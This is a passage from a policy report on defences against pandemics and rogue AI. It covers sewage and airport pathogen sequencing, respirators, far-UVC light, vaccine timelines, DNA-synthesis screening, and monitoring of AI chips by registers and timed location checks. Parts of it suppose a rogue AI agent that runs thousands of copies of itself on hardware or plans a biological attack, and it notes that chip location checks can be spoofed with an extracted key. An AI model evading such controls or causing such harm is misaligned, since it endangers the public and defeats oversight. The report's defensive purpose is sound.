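The reviewers also have to explain unusual findings that turn out to be harmless. In November 2025 SecureBio found mumps virus downstream of an international airport, with several differences from the strains then circulating. It exactly matched a vaccine strain that isn't used in the United States, so the likely source was a traveller vaccinated shortly before flying. An unknown virus would have no such match, so analysts would need to rule out contamination, sequence more of the sample and look for the same virus elsewhere.

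The last step is deciding what to do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a scenario in which sewage from three large US cities contains a respiratory virus that differs by 15 percent from known influenza strains. The data are ready within 24 hours, but it is unclear who decides whether the threat is real, how much evidence should trigger a response, and who has the authority to act. A government that hasn't settled these questions beforehand could easily lose the days it gains from faster laboratory work.

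Hospitals can use the same method on swabs or blood. A sick person's sample contains a much larger share of the pathogen, so the laboratory can read far fewer fragments. However, hospital testing only covers people who come in. So far hospitals use the method on a small scale, for instance to investigate fever in travellers returning to the UK, according to Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown*. SecureBio also pays staff to collect nasal swabs in Boston and sequences them in batches. By March 2026 it had more than 16,000 swabs.

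### How many people are infected at detection

Whether sequencing gives an early warning depends on how much of the sewage's genetic material comes from the virus. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this share by comparing data from four earlier sewage studies with estimates of how many people had each of 11 viruses at the time.

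Let R be the virus's share of all fragments in a week when 1 percent of the population catches it. The share rises and falls in proportion to new infections. If a laboratory reads n fragments every week, it will have seen about n × R × C fragments of the virus by the time C percent of the population has caught it. If it needs T such fragments to detect the virus, then

C = T / (n × R).

Grimm and colleagues mostly used T = 100. The table gives their results for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in the three studies that could measure it. The last column applies the formula to a laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week, counting each pair as one.

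| Where the sewage came from | R | Weekly fragments to detect at 1 percent | Share infected at detection with a billion a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 430 million | 0.43 percent |
| Southern California | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 billion | 1.7 percent |
| Ohio | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 260 billion | not detected |

In a city of a million people with the Bay Area's results, about 4,300 people would have caught the virus before the laboratory had enough fragments to detect it. The Nucleic Acid Observatory puts the cost of sequencing at under $1,000 per billion fragments, an eighth of what it had estimated two years earlier. Reading a billion fragments a week would therefore cost roughly $1,000, plus staff and sample preparation. To detect the virus when 0.01 percent of the city, or 100 people, had caught it, the laboratory would have to read 43 billion fragments a week, for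 about $43,000. Grimm and colleagues' cost model gives $1.98 million a year for this case, or $38,000 a week.

The Ohio figure shows the risk of relying on the best case. R varied more than 600-fold for the same virus, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in infection rates. Stormwater, time spent in the sewer and laboratory methods could all contribute. A government that paid for a billion fragments a week at every site could get good protection in one city and almost none in another without knowing it. To avoid this, it would first have to measure R at each site using a common virus.

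How much sequencing is needed also depends on the virus. Norovirus spreads through faeces, and in the Bay Area data the laboratory would need only 8 million fragments a week to detect it at 1 percent, about a fiftieth as many as for SARS-CoV-2. Influenza is harder to detect. *Predicting Influenza Abundance in Wastewater Metagenomic Sequencing Data* found that it makes up a smaller share of the fragments than SARS-CoV-2 does, so a new influenza virus could be well established before sewage sequencing detected it.

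Hybrid capture sharply cuts costs for viruses on its list. For SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01 percent, the Bay Area cost fell from $1.98 million a year to $69,100. But the effect on viruses outside the list was erratic. One type of norovirus became 25 times as abundant in one study and fell to a fifth of its original abundance in another. Capture is a good way to watch for relatives of known threats, but a system built to find a truly new pathogen can't depend on it alone.

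The threshold of 100 fragments is also a choice. With a threshold of 10, the Bay Area city would detect the virus after 430 infections instead of 4,300. For a known virus, a few fragments can be enough. CASPER once picked up measles from what appears to have been a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio cautions that nobody has counted the cases the network missed, so it may not usually be this sensitive. Analysts will want more evidence than this before they tell a government that a new virus is spreading.

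### What faster processing gains

The outbreak keeps growing while the sample is in the laboratory. If the number of infections doubles every d days and the alarm comes D days after sampling, the share infected at the alarm is

C × 2^(D/d).

The table starts from the Bay Area's 0.43 percent and compares a fast outbreak with a slow one.

| Days from sample to alarm | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 30 days |
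|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 percent | 0.59 percent |
| 7 | 2.2 percent | 0.51 percent |
| 5 | 1.4 percent | 0.48 percent |
| 3 | 0.86 percent | 0.46 percent |
| 1 | 0.54 percent | 0.44 percent |

CASPER's fastest alert took seven days, from collecting a sample on 9 March 2026 to telling a local health official about measles on 16 March. SecureBio sees a way to cut this to five days, or to three with much more money. Grimm thinks a national system could have wastewater data within 48 hours and swab data within 24.

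In the fast outbreak, cutting the delay from seven days to three reduces the number of infections when the alarm sounds by 60 percent. A laboratory that kept the seven-day delay would need to read 2.5 times as many fragments to achieve the same reduction. In the slow outbreak, the same cut in delay reduces that number by only 9 percent.

More sequencing, by contrast, saves more time in a slow outbreak. Reading ten times as many fragments brings detection forward by about 3.3 doublings, which is 10 days in the fast outbreak and 100 in the slow one. Spending on sequencing therefore helps most against stealth pathogens, if they spread slowly, while faster laboratory work helps most against something like the early strains of COVID-19. Sampling more often also helps with a fast outbreak, since a virus that reaches the sewer the day after a weekly sample goes unnoticed for another six days.

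### Watching hospitals and airports

*Threat Net* (Sharma, Pannu and colleagues, 2023) proposes metagenomic sequencing for patients with symptoms in emergency departments. The network would cover hospitals that serve 30 percent of the US population and cost $400 million to $800 million a year. In the paper's simulation, it has a 95 percent chance of detecting a new virus like SARS-CoV-2 by the time ten infected people have gone to an emergency department and 79 people have been infected nationwide.

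A rough calculation shows where the 95 percent comes from. If each of the ten patients has a 30 percent chance of going to a hospital in the network, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent.

Imperfect tests could account for the rest. Detection at 79 infections is far earlier than at 4,300 in a single city, but it depends on about one in eight infected people soon feeling ill enough to seek emergency care. With a stealth pathogen, the tenth patient might not seek emergency care until after tens of thousands of infections.

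*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) supports this division of labour. It simulated three detection systems for a deployed military population. Environmental sampling detected a virus like SARS-CoV-2 fastest, followed by wearable sensors and then by sequencing samples from people with symptoms. The first two lost their advantage when the disease spread very easily, or when most infected people soon developed symptoms. This ranking seems to contradict Threat Net's early detection, but a military base is much smaller than a country. Both results also come from simulations, so only a trial of environmental sampling and sequencing in the same place would settle which is faster.

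Travellers are another group worth sampling, because they carry new pathogens between countries. SecureBio also found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft wastewater than in city sewage. It did this work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo, and McLaren (2026) describes it in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*. The result is preliminary, but if it holds, a laboratory could read fewer fragments from each aircraft sample.

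The American proposals differ widely in cost:

| Proposal | What it samples | Expected detection | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Emergency patients, 30 percent of the US population | 79 infections | $400–800 million |
| Grimm | Nasal swabs at 20 airports | Before 0.015 percent of air travellers have it | $44 million |
| Grimm | Aircraft wastewater at 6 airports | Before 0.04 percent of travellers have it | $10 million |
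| Grimm | Respiratory samples that tested negative for known viruses | No figure | $26 million |
| Adalja and colleagues | Sewage from 1,000 areas, twice a week | No figure | $52 million |

The last estimate assumes that other cities can match Houston, where a state-funded programme sequences a sewage sample for as little as $500. Even if the true cost were three times as high, sewage and traveller sampling together would cost much less than Threat Net. A government that wanted to detect both fast and slow pathogens could start with those two methods and add hospitals later.

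### What existing programmes suggest about buildout time

The best precedent is the CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance System, which began in September 2020. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system grew from 295 sites covering about 12 percent of the population in 2020 to nearly 2,000 sites covering 45 percent in 2023, then stopped growing. The median time from sampling to reporting fell from 14 days in 2022 to 7 in 2023.

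The United States took about three years to build a system covering just under half its population, during a pandemic and with generous emergency funding. The resulting network can collect samples and share results, but it mostly uses PCR, so it is not suited to finding unknown pathogens.

Adding a new test to the finished network was quicker. The number of sites testing for H5 influenza rose from 25 in 2023 to 551 after a dangerous strain of bird flu reached US dairy cattle in 2024. This suggests that an existing network can add a test for another pathogen within a year. Adding metagenomic sequencing is a larger change than adding one more PCR test, because it needs different machines, far more computing and people who can interpret the results.

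CASPER is the closest precedent for that. Between December 2023 and December 2025 it collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people, or about 4 percent of the US population. If coverage doubled every year, it would reach 45 percent in another three and a half years. Growth could be faster with more money. In the second quarter of 2025, the network's two laboratories sequenced twice as much as in the first, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). The largest part of a grant to the Observatory from the funder Open Philanthropy was $3.03 million, a tiny sum by the standards of national defence, for scaling up to three large sequencing runs a week.

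The UK has gone further with sampling. The UK Health Security Agency's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes PRISM, a programme that covers about 25 million people in England, more than two-fifths of the population. It reached that scale quickly because it uses sites where the agency already tested for polio. PRISM tests each sample for several known pathogens and has also begun untargeted sequencing. A further £3 million will pay for new sites and more automation. The agency still has to check that its data are reliable before using them widely, and it hopes to make PRISM permanent but has not promised to. Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026) reports that scientists in Switzerland, who already test sewage for influenza, COVID-19 and another common respiratory virus, now want to look for unknown threats too.

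Grimm estimates that the US could build a metagenomic system in two to three years for up to $100 million a year, and that the software to analyse the data would take two to four years. The record since 2020 makes this plausible for a country that already collects samples and has the money. A country starting with nothing would also have to build the collection network, so four to five years would be more realistic. Both timelines are much longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models have trailed frontier models in hacking. In a head start that short, a government could speed up its laboratories and automate more of the analysis, but only if the network were already running.

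The United States is shrinking its network. Adalja and colleagues report that the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency funds. That fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. The old budget supported about 1,500 sites, so a proportional cut would leave about 290, almost exactly as many as in 2020. The loss of coverage might be smaller, because officials could keep the sites that serve the most people, and some of the old budget went to airports and research. But trained staff will leave in the meantime, and rebuilding would take some of the three years again.

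Adalja and colleagues also found obstacles besides money. The defence department and the CDC run largely separate systems, and in some cases nobody routinely passes airport results to the nearest city. The technology for sharing the data exists, so officials could fix this during a head start.

### Why one country's system isn't enough

An American or British system mainly protects against outbreaks that start at home. Suppose a virus whose infections double every three days starts in a city without monitoring and reaches an equally large monitored city two weeks later. The outbreak in the first city is then about 25 times as large as the one in the second. When 0.43 percent of people in the monitored city have caught the virus, the laboratory still hasn't reported anything, and about 11 percent of people in the first city have caught it.

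A global system would have to cover many more places than any government does now. Barron writes in *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* that dozens of countries have wastewater programmes, which leaves many of the world's nearly 200 countries without one. Most of these programmes test for known pathogens. CASPER and PRISM together reach at most 38 million people with untargeted sequencing, or less than half a percent of the world's population.

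Gaps in coverage are largest where sewers are rare. In much of sub-Saharan Africa and rural South Asia, most toilets drain into pits or tanks, so sampling at treatment plants would miss most people even if governments paid for it. Clinics there would have to supply more of the samples. Rich countries have gaps too. CASPER has no sites in 41 US states, and the CDC's network covers cities better than the countryside.

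Scientists have shown they can sample wastewater on every inhabited continent. *Unveiling the global urban virome through wastewater metagenomics* analyses sewage collected from 62 cities on six continents between 2017 and 2019, and identifies more than 2,500 virus species. But this was a research project, not a warning system. The next worldwide effort, announced in the University of Bath's *Global initiative will harness wastewater as an early warning system* (2026), is a single day of coordinated sampling on 31 March 2027. Its organisers hope it will lead to one of the first global wastewater monitoring networks.

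Countries also need rules for sharing what they find. On 20 May 2025, the World Health Organization's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. They postponed an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Countries can't ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now hope to finish it for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

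Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates were still discussing three questions that are important for early warning: what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Delegates told the network that they saw no reason to rush.

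Governments are understandably cautious about sharing data on new pathogens. A country that shares a sequence quickly may help foreign companies to make a vaccine that its own people can't get. It may also face travel restrictions. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days. Without better terms for countries that share, some governments will be slow to look for new pathogens and even slower to announce them.

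If the annex passes in May 2027, the 60 ratifications that the agreement needs will probably take at least another year. If it then takes three or four years to build sampling where there is none, a global system would be ready in 2031 or 2032 at the earliest, about five years from now. Governments can start building before the agreement takes effect, but the agreement would affect whether a warning in one country reaches the others in time.

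A more limited version could be ready much sooner. Laboratories at a few dozen large airports could sequence wastewater from arriving aircraft, which would provide some information about countries that have no monitoring of their own. Governments could probably set this up in one to two years if they paid for it now, because the CDC already collects such samples and a small number of airports handle much of the world's long-distance travel. The warning would come later than it would from monitoring where the outbreak began, since enough people must first catch the virus there for some of them to board a plane. The system would also miss outbreaks in places that few people fly from.

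## Stopping an outbreak after the warning

Early warning of a new virus helps only if people can then slow its spread or protect themselves from it. A vaccine usually takes longest to arrive. In 2021, as Devex recounts, the G7 governments set up the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. But a virus can spread very far in that time. If cases double every five days and nothing slows them, 100 days is 20 doublings, and cases grow by a factor of

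2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

The proposed hospital network Threat Net would detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 after about 79 infections. If infections then doubled every five days, about 83 million people would have caught it a hundred days later.

Measures that work against any virus can slow this growth without waiting for scientists to study the new one. Suppose each infected person infects R others, five days later. Over 100 days, cases then grow by a factor of R²⁰:

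| Transmissions prevented | R | Growth in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1,048,576-fold |
| 25 percent | 1.5 | 3,325-fold |
| 40 percent | 1.2 | 38-fold |
| 50 percent | 1.0 | none |

Preventing a quarter of transmissions therefore cuts the number of cases on day 100 more than 300-fold, but only if prevention starts on day 1, so governments have to buy the equipment before the outbreak. A virus as contagious as measles would be much harder to slow. If each person infected 15 others, stopping its growth would require preventing 93 percent of transmissions.

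### Respirators for essential workers

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes in. The disposable kind, the N95, costs about $1. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the price of a reusable one with replaceable filters at $20 to $40, and a worker can wear it for thousands of shifts. The facepiece often lasts ten years in storage, and the filters last about five. A stockpile of reusable respirators needs about 1.5 percent of the warehouse space of an equivalent stock of N95s.

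The people who supply food, water and power need them most urgently. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* that mass labour shortages could severely restrict a country's ability to meet its people's basic needs.

In 2008 the US workplace safety agency estimated that protecting one health worker through an influenza pandemic would take either 480 disposable respirators, for about $240, or one reusable respirator with three filters, for $40 (*Numbers unmasked*, 2008). The table applies those figures to 50 million essential workers, roughly the number in the United States.

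| | Disposable | Reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators needed | 24 billion | 50 million |
| Cost at 2008 prices | $12 billion | $2 billion |

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 3M doubled its worldwide N95 output to about 1.1 billion a year. At that rate, making 24 billion would take almost 22 years. Fifty million reusable respirators would take just over four years at a million a month.

Even so, the US national stockpile consists mostly of foreign-made disposable respirators, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025), and raising the supply in an emergency can take months. In *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), the Center proposed an initial purchase of 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, enough for 0.4 percent of the 50 million workers.

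Apart from cost, reusable respirators may be necessary because N95s may not protect people well enough. ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people in disasters, cites an analysis that found N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

The political work could take as long as the manufacturing. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* allows two to three years for a campaign to persuade one government to commit to a stockpile. The stockpile would have to protect critical workers for six months, and officials would have to keep using and replacing the stock so it didn't expire.

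### Cleaner indoor air

Respirators protect people only while they wear them, but clean air protects everyone in a room. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, the amount in the air settles at a level proportional to

1 / (air changes per hour).

An air change means supplying as much clean air as the room holds. Since 2023, the CDC has recommended at least five air changes an hour. Raising the rate from two to five cuts the amount of virus in the air by 60 percent. This protects people less when they talk face to face, because the virus reaches the listener before the room air dilutes it.

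Filtration is the quickest way to do this. Anyone can build a filtration unit for less than about $100 by taping four or five furnace filters to a household fan. If the 50 million essential workers shared rooms in groups of ten, and each room needed two units, they would need 10 million units, costing about $1 billion. The true number could be quite different, since many of these people work outdoors or in large halls. Production could grow quickly because the parts are ordinary consumer goods, but the fans are noisy and someone has to replace the filters.

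Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) could clean air much faster. At a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, it damages viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022 researchers in Britain and the United States tested it in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. The lamps reduced airborne bacteria by about 98 percent, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour. They could be less effective in a real office, which has furniture, shadows and people moving about.

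The evidence that far-UVC light is safe is good but incomplete. According to slides on the website of the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, there is extensive evidence that it is safe for skin and eyes within current exposure limits, and it has no significant effect on air quality in real rooms. *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* (2024), a review of the research, calls for trials with high doses over long periods. Such trials matter because a shop assistant might spend 40 hours a week under the lamps for years.

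Standards for far-UVC lamps are also behind. Lamps vary in how well they block longer, more harmful wavelengths, so a safe exposure time for one may be too long for another. A report by the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, discussed in Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025), identifies missing exposure guidelines and product standards as bottlenecks. Without guidelines and standards, hospitals don't have the regulatory confidence to install the lamps. ISO's *UV-C Devices* (2026), an international standard on exposure, has reached its final draft and should remove part of this obstacle.

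Production would then have to grow from a small base. If manufacturers made 100,000 lamps in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would need almost seven years to make 10 million in total. Governments could shorten this by ordering in advance, but few will do so before the standards are settled.

### From the first test to a test in every home

Tests come next, because they can't be designed until someone knows what to test for. They can slow an outbreak by showing infected people that they should stay at home.

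Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 11 January 2020, and two days later the World Health Organization posted instructions for a PCR test developed by a laboratory in Berlin. But the CDC's own test had a faulty component, which delayed testing in the United States for weeks. The FDA did not authorise a test that people could buy without a prescription and use entirely at home until 15 December, eleven months after the genome was published.

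The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes similar problems today. Developers struggle to get samples of new pathogens, and each regulator has its own procedure. Companies also have little commercial reason to develop a test for a disease that may never spread.

### How COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months

Moderna's vaccine has the clearest timetable, because the company designed it directly from the published genome.

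| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Making and checking doses for a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, to the first results | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Review and US authorisation | 16 November–18 December | 32 |
| **Total** | | **342** |

The British regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine slightly earlier, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. Russia and China had approved vaccines in the summer, before large trials had shown that they worked.

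Design took less than 1 percent of Moderna's time and trials took 72 percent. The large trial had to wait for people to fall ill. Half of its 30,000 volunteers received a placebo, and the first results came after 95 had caught COVID-19, 90 of them in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. The estimated protection was therefore

1 − 5/90 ≈ 94 percent.

A faster outbreak would have produced those 95 cases sooner, but each volunteer still needed two doses four weeks apart and then two weeks to develop protection.

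Making and delivering the vaccines took even longer than the trials. About half the world's people had completed their first course of vaccination by January 2022, two years after the genome was published. In low-income countries, only about one person in ten had received at least one dose by then.

Existing drugs helped Covid patients sooner than new ones did. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the seriously ill. Paxlovid, a pill designed to target the virus itself, received US authorisation in December 2021, more than 23 months after the virus's genome was published.

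### Progress on the 100 Days Mission

To have a vaccine in 100 days, researchers would have to do most of the work beforehand. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, plans to develop prototypes for whole families of viruses. When a new member of a family appears, scientists would change only the part of the vaccine specific to that virus, and regulators could rely on earlier safety data. Regulators would then first authorise the new vaccine with much less evidence about it than they had in 2020. The plan would help less against a virus from an unfamiliar family.

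The secretariat's January 2026 report finds that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Overall research funding for pandemic tests, drugs and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and deeper cuts followed in 2025. The United States closed Project NextGen, which had been developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a group of centres that searched for antiviral drugs. Drugs are the weakest area. Most candidates are at an early stage, and developers have dropped several.

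There has been some progress. A coalition to develop new antivirals was due to start work in 2026, nine African countries have medicines regulators that meet a WHO standard, and Rwanda has written the mission into its national plan. But the procedures for using these in an emergency are still largely untested, and the secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

Even complete success, with a vaccine authorised on day 100, would leave people unprotected until doses reached them. If deliveries took as long as they did for COVID-19, half the world would still be waiting more than a year later.

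### Screening orders for DNA

Governments can also make an attack harder to prepare by having companies screen orders for custom DNA. Researchers order this DNA by sending a company the sequence they want built. The company compares the sequence with known dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. It can then refuse the order or report it.

Making nucleic acid screening compulsory has taken a long time. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private companies took the first steps after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Its first policy with verification and real penalties came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

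NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people who receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must generally block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

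Few other places have binding rules:

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Required for federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027 |
| California | Required for all sales in the state, with fines of up to $5,000 a day |
| European Union | Proposed for all providers, adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance, with legislation under consideration |
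| New Zealand | Bill stalled |
| China and India | No national rules |

The international entries come mainly from Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), and The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports the British plans. The California law (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026) refers only to the federal framework of September 2024. The federal government replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the law, so companies may have to follow two sets of rules until California's legislature changes the law.

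The largest gap is in who has to comply. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 providers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined an industry group whose members screen.

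American rules can affect some foreign companies, because US buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US requirements could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Their estimate is for rules that cover the whole US market, so a policy limited to federally funded buyers should achieve less.

There are technical gaps too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, welcomes the policy but thinks some of its wording leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use and that making DNA from scratch isn't the only way to alter a pathogen. AI tools may also design dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything on a list.

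The funder Sentinel Bio aims, by 2030, for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Since an attacker needs only one company that fails, Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it hard to tell which companies would fail.

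### How long each measure would take

These are rough estimates, counted from December 2026 unless the table gives another starting point.

| Measure | Buildout time |
|---|---|
| Reusable respirators for US essential workers | 4–7 years, or 2–4 if the government commits now and several factories share the work |
| Filter units in essential workplaces | 1–2 years once funded |
| Far-UVC lamps in the same workplaces | 7–10 years |
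| Laboratory tests for a new virus | Days to weeks after its genome is known |
| Home tests for a new virus | Up to 11 months after its genome is known |
| Vaccine for a new virus | 11 months to authorisation and 2 years to half the world, as with COVID-19 |
| DNA screening for federally funded US buyers | 10 months |
| DNA screening at most companies worldwide | At least 3–4 years |

Filter units are the best option for a government that starts late. Within a head start of four to seven months, it could install them in many hospitals and power stations and hand out whatever respirators it already had, but it could not stockpile enough new respirators for everyone who needs one.

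### Whether biology favours the attacker

Many biosecurity researchers think attackers have the advantage. A contagious virus copies itself, so the cost of an attack barely depends on how many people it harms, while the cost of defense rises with every person protected. Attackers also choose which virus to release and when, and developing a vaccine against it takes months. A pandemic would threaten a rogue AI agent less than a human attacker, because the agent can't be infected.

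Others argue that defenders can gain the advantage by relying on physical barriers. However cleverly an airborne virus is designed, it still has to travel in particles that a good filter will catch. The attacker also has to make the virus in a laboratory and can't easily find out how well it spreads among people. A $40 respirator for each of the world's 8 billion people would cost $320 billion, about an eighth of the world's annual military spending. That is expensive but possible, although small children couldn't wear the respirators.

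Esvelt accepts much of both arguments. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he warned that many more people would soon be able to cause pandemics, and he recommended better respirators and germicidal light because they work even when the virus is unknown. The political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have described a more general pattern, in which growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once the defender has closed the gaps in its defenses. With respirators for 0.4 percent of essential workers, the defender would still have nearly all of those gaps to close.

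Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that attackers have less reason to start an outbreak if they expect the target country to limit it and recover. Their framework also includes tracing attacks to their source, which may do little to deter a rogue agent that doesn't fear punishment. But such an agent might still abandon a plan it expected to fail.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Attackers have the advantage today because most of the respirators, filters and lamps don't exist yet, and a faster vaccine wouldn't remove that advantage in the first 100 days. People who argue that defenders have the advantage are describing a world that has already spent several years and many billions of dollars on these barriers.

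## Monitoring the chips that AI runs on

Chip monitoring targets the rogue agent itself, which can't run without hardware, while patches, respirators and air filters protect the targets of an attack. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and an agent would also need many chips to run thousands of copies of itself. Few factories can make such chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A government that knew where the chips were and what they were being used for could notice an unexplained training run and cut off its power.

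Most existing work on chip monitoring aims to enforce the export controls that have kept the most advanced US-designed chips from China since 2022. Tools designed against smuggling solve only part of the problem of rogue agents, because an agent may only need to log in to hardware that is already installed, without moving any across a border.

### Registering sales and owners

A chip register would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip, and sellers would have to report each resale. Officials could then ask an owner to account for any missing chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, combines a register of this kind with electronic location checks. Dorsey (2026) complains of the chips in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that "we have no idea where they go". Researchers can only estimate where they are. Bogaart, Mantell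 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

The database would be simple to build, since manufacturers already number their chips, but harder to keep accurate. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is a chance to divert it. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

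Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, long denied that they were reaching China this way. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee with regret that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also told senators that Nvidia can't control how its chips move through the supply chain (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the routes through purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Huang said Nvidia learns about some of its customers' partners from news reports. If so, a register that relies on sellers' honesty will have large gaps.

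### Checking where a chip is

A location check tests whether a chip is where the register puts it. The leading method works by timing a signal. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

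d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds is no more than 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, because the signal would need at least 29 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer.

Researchers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update (new low-level software) for chips that customers already own.

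Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared five ways to check for diverted chips, including inspections by video and by mail. Only timed signals and physical inspections met the researchers' standards for accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A well-resourced opponent could also fake a location, for instance by extracting a chip's secret key and using it to answer from a permitted country. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip.

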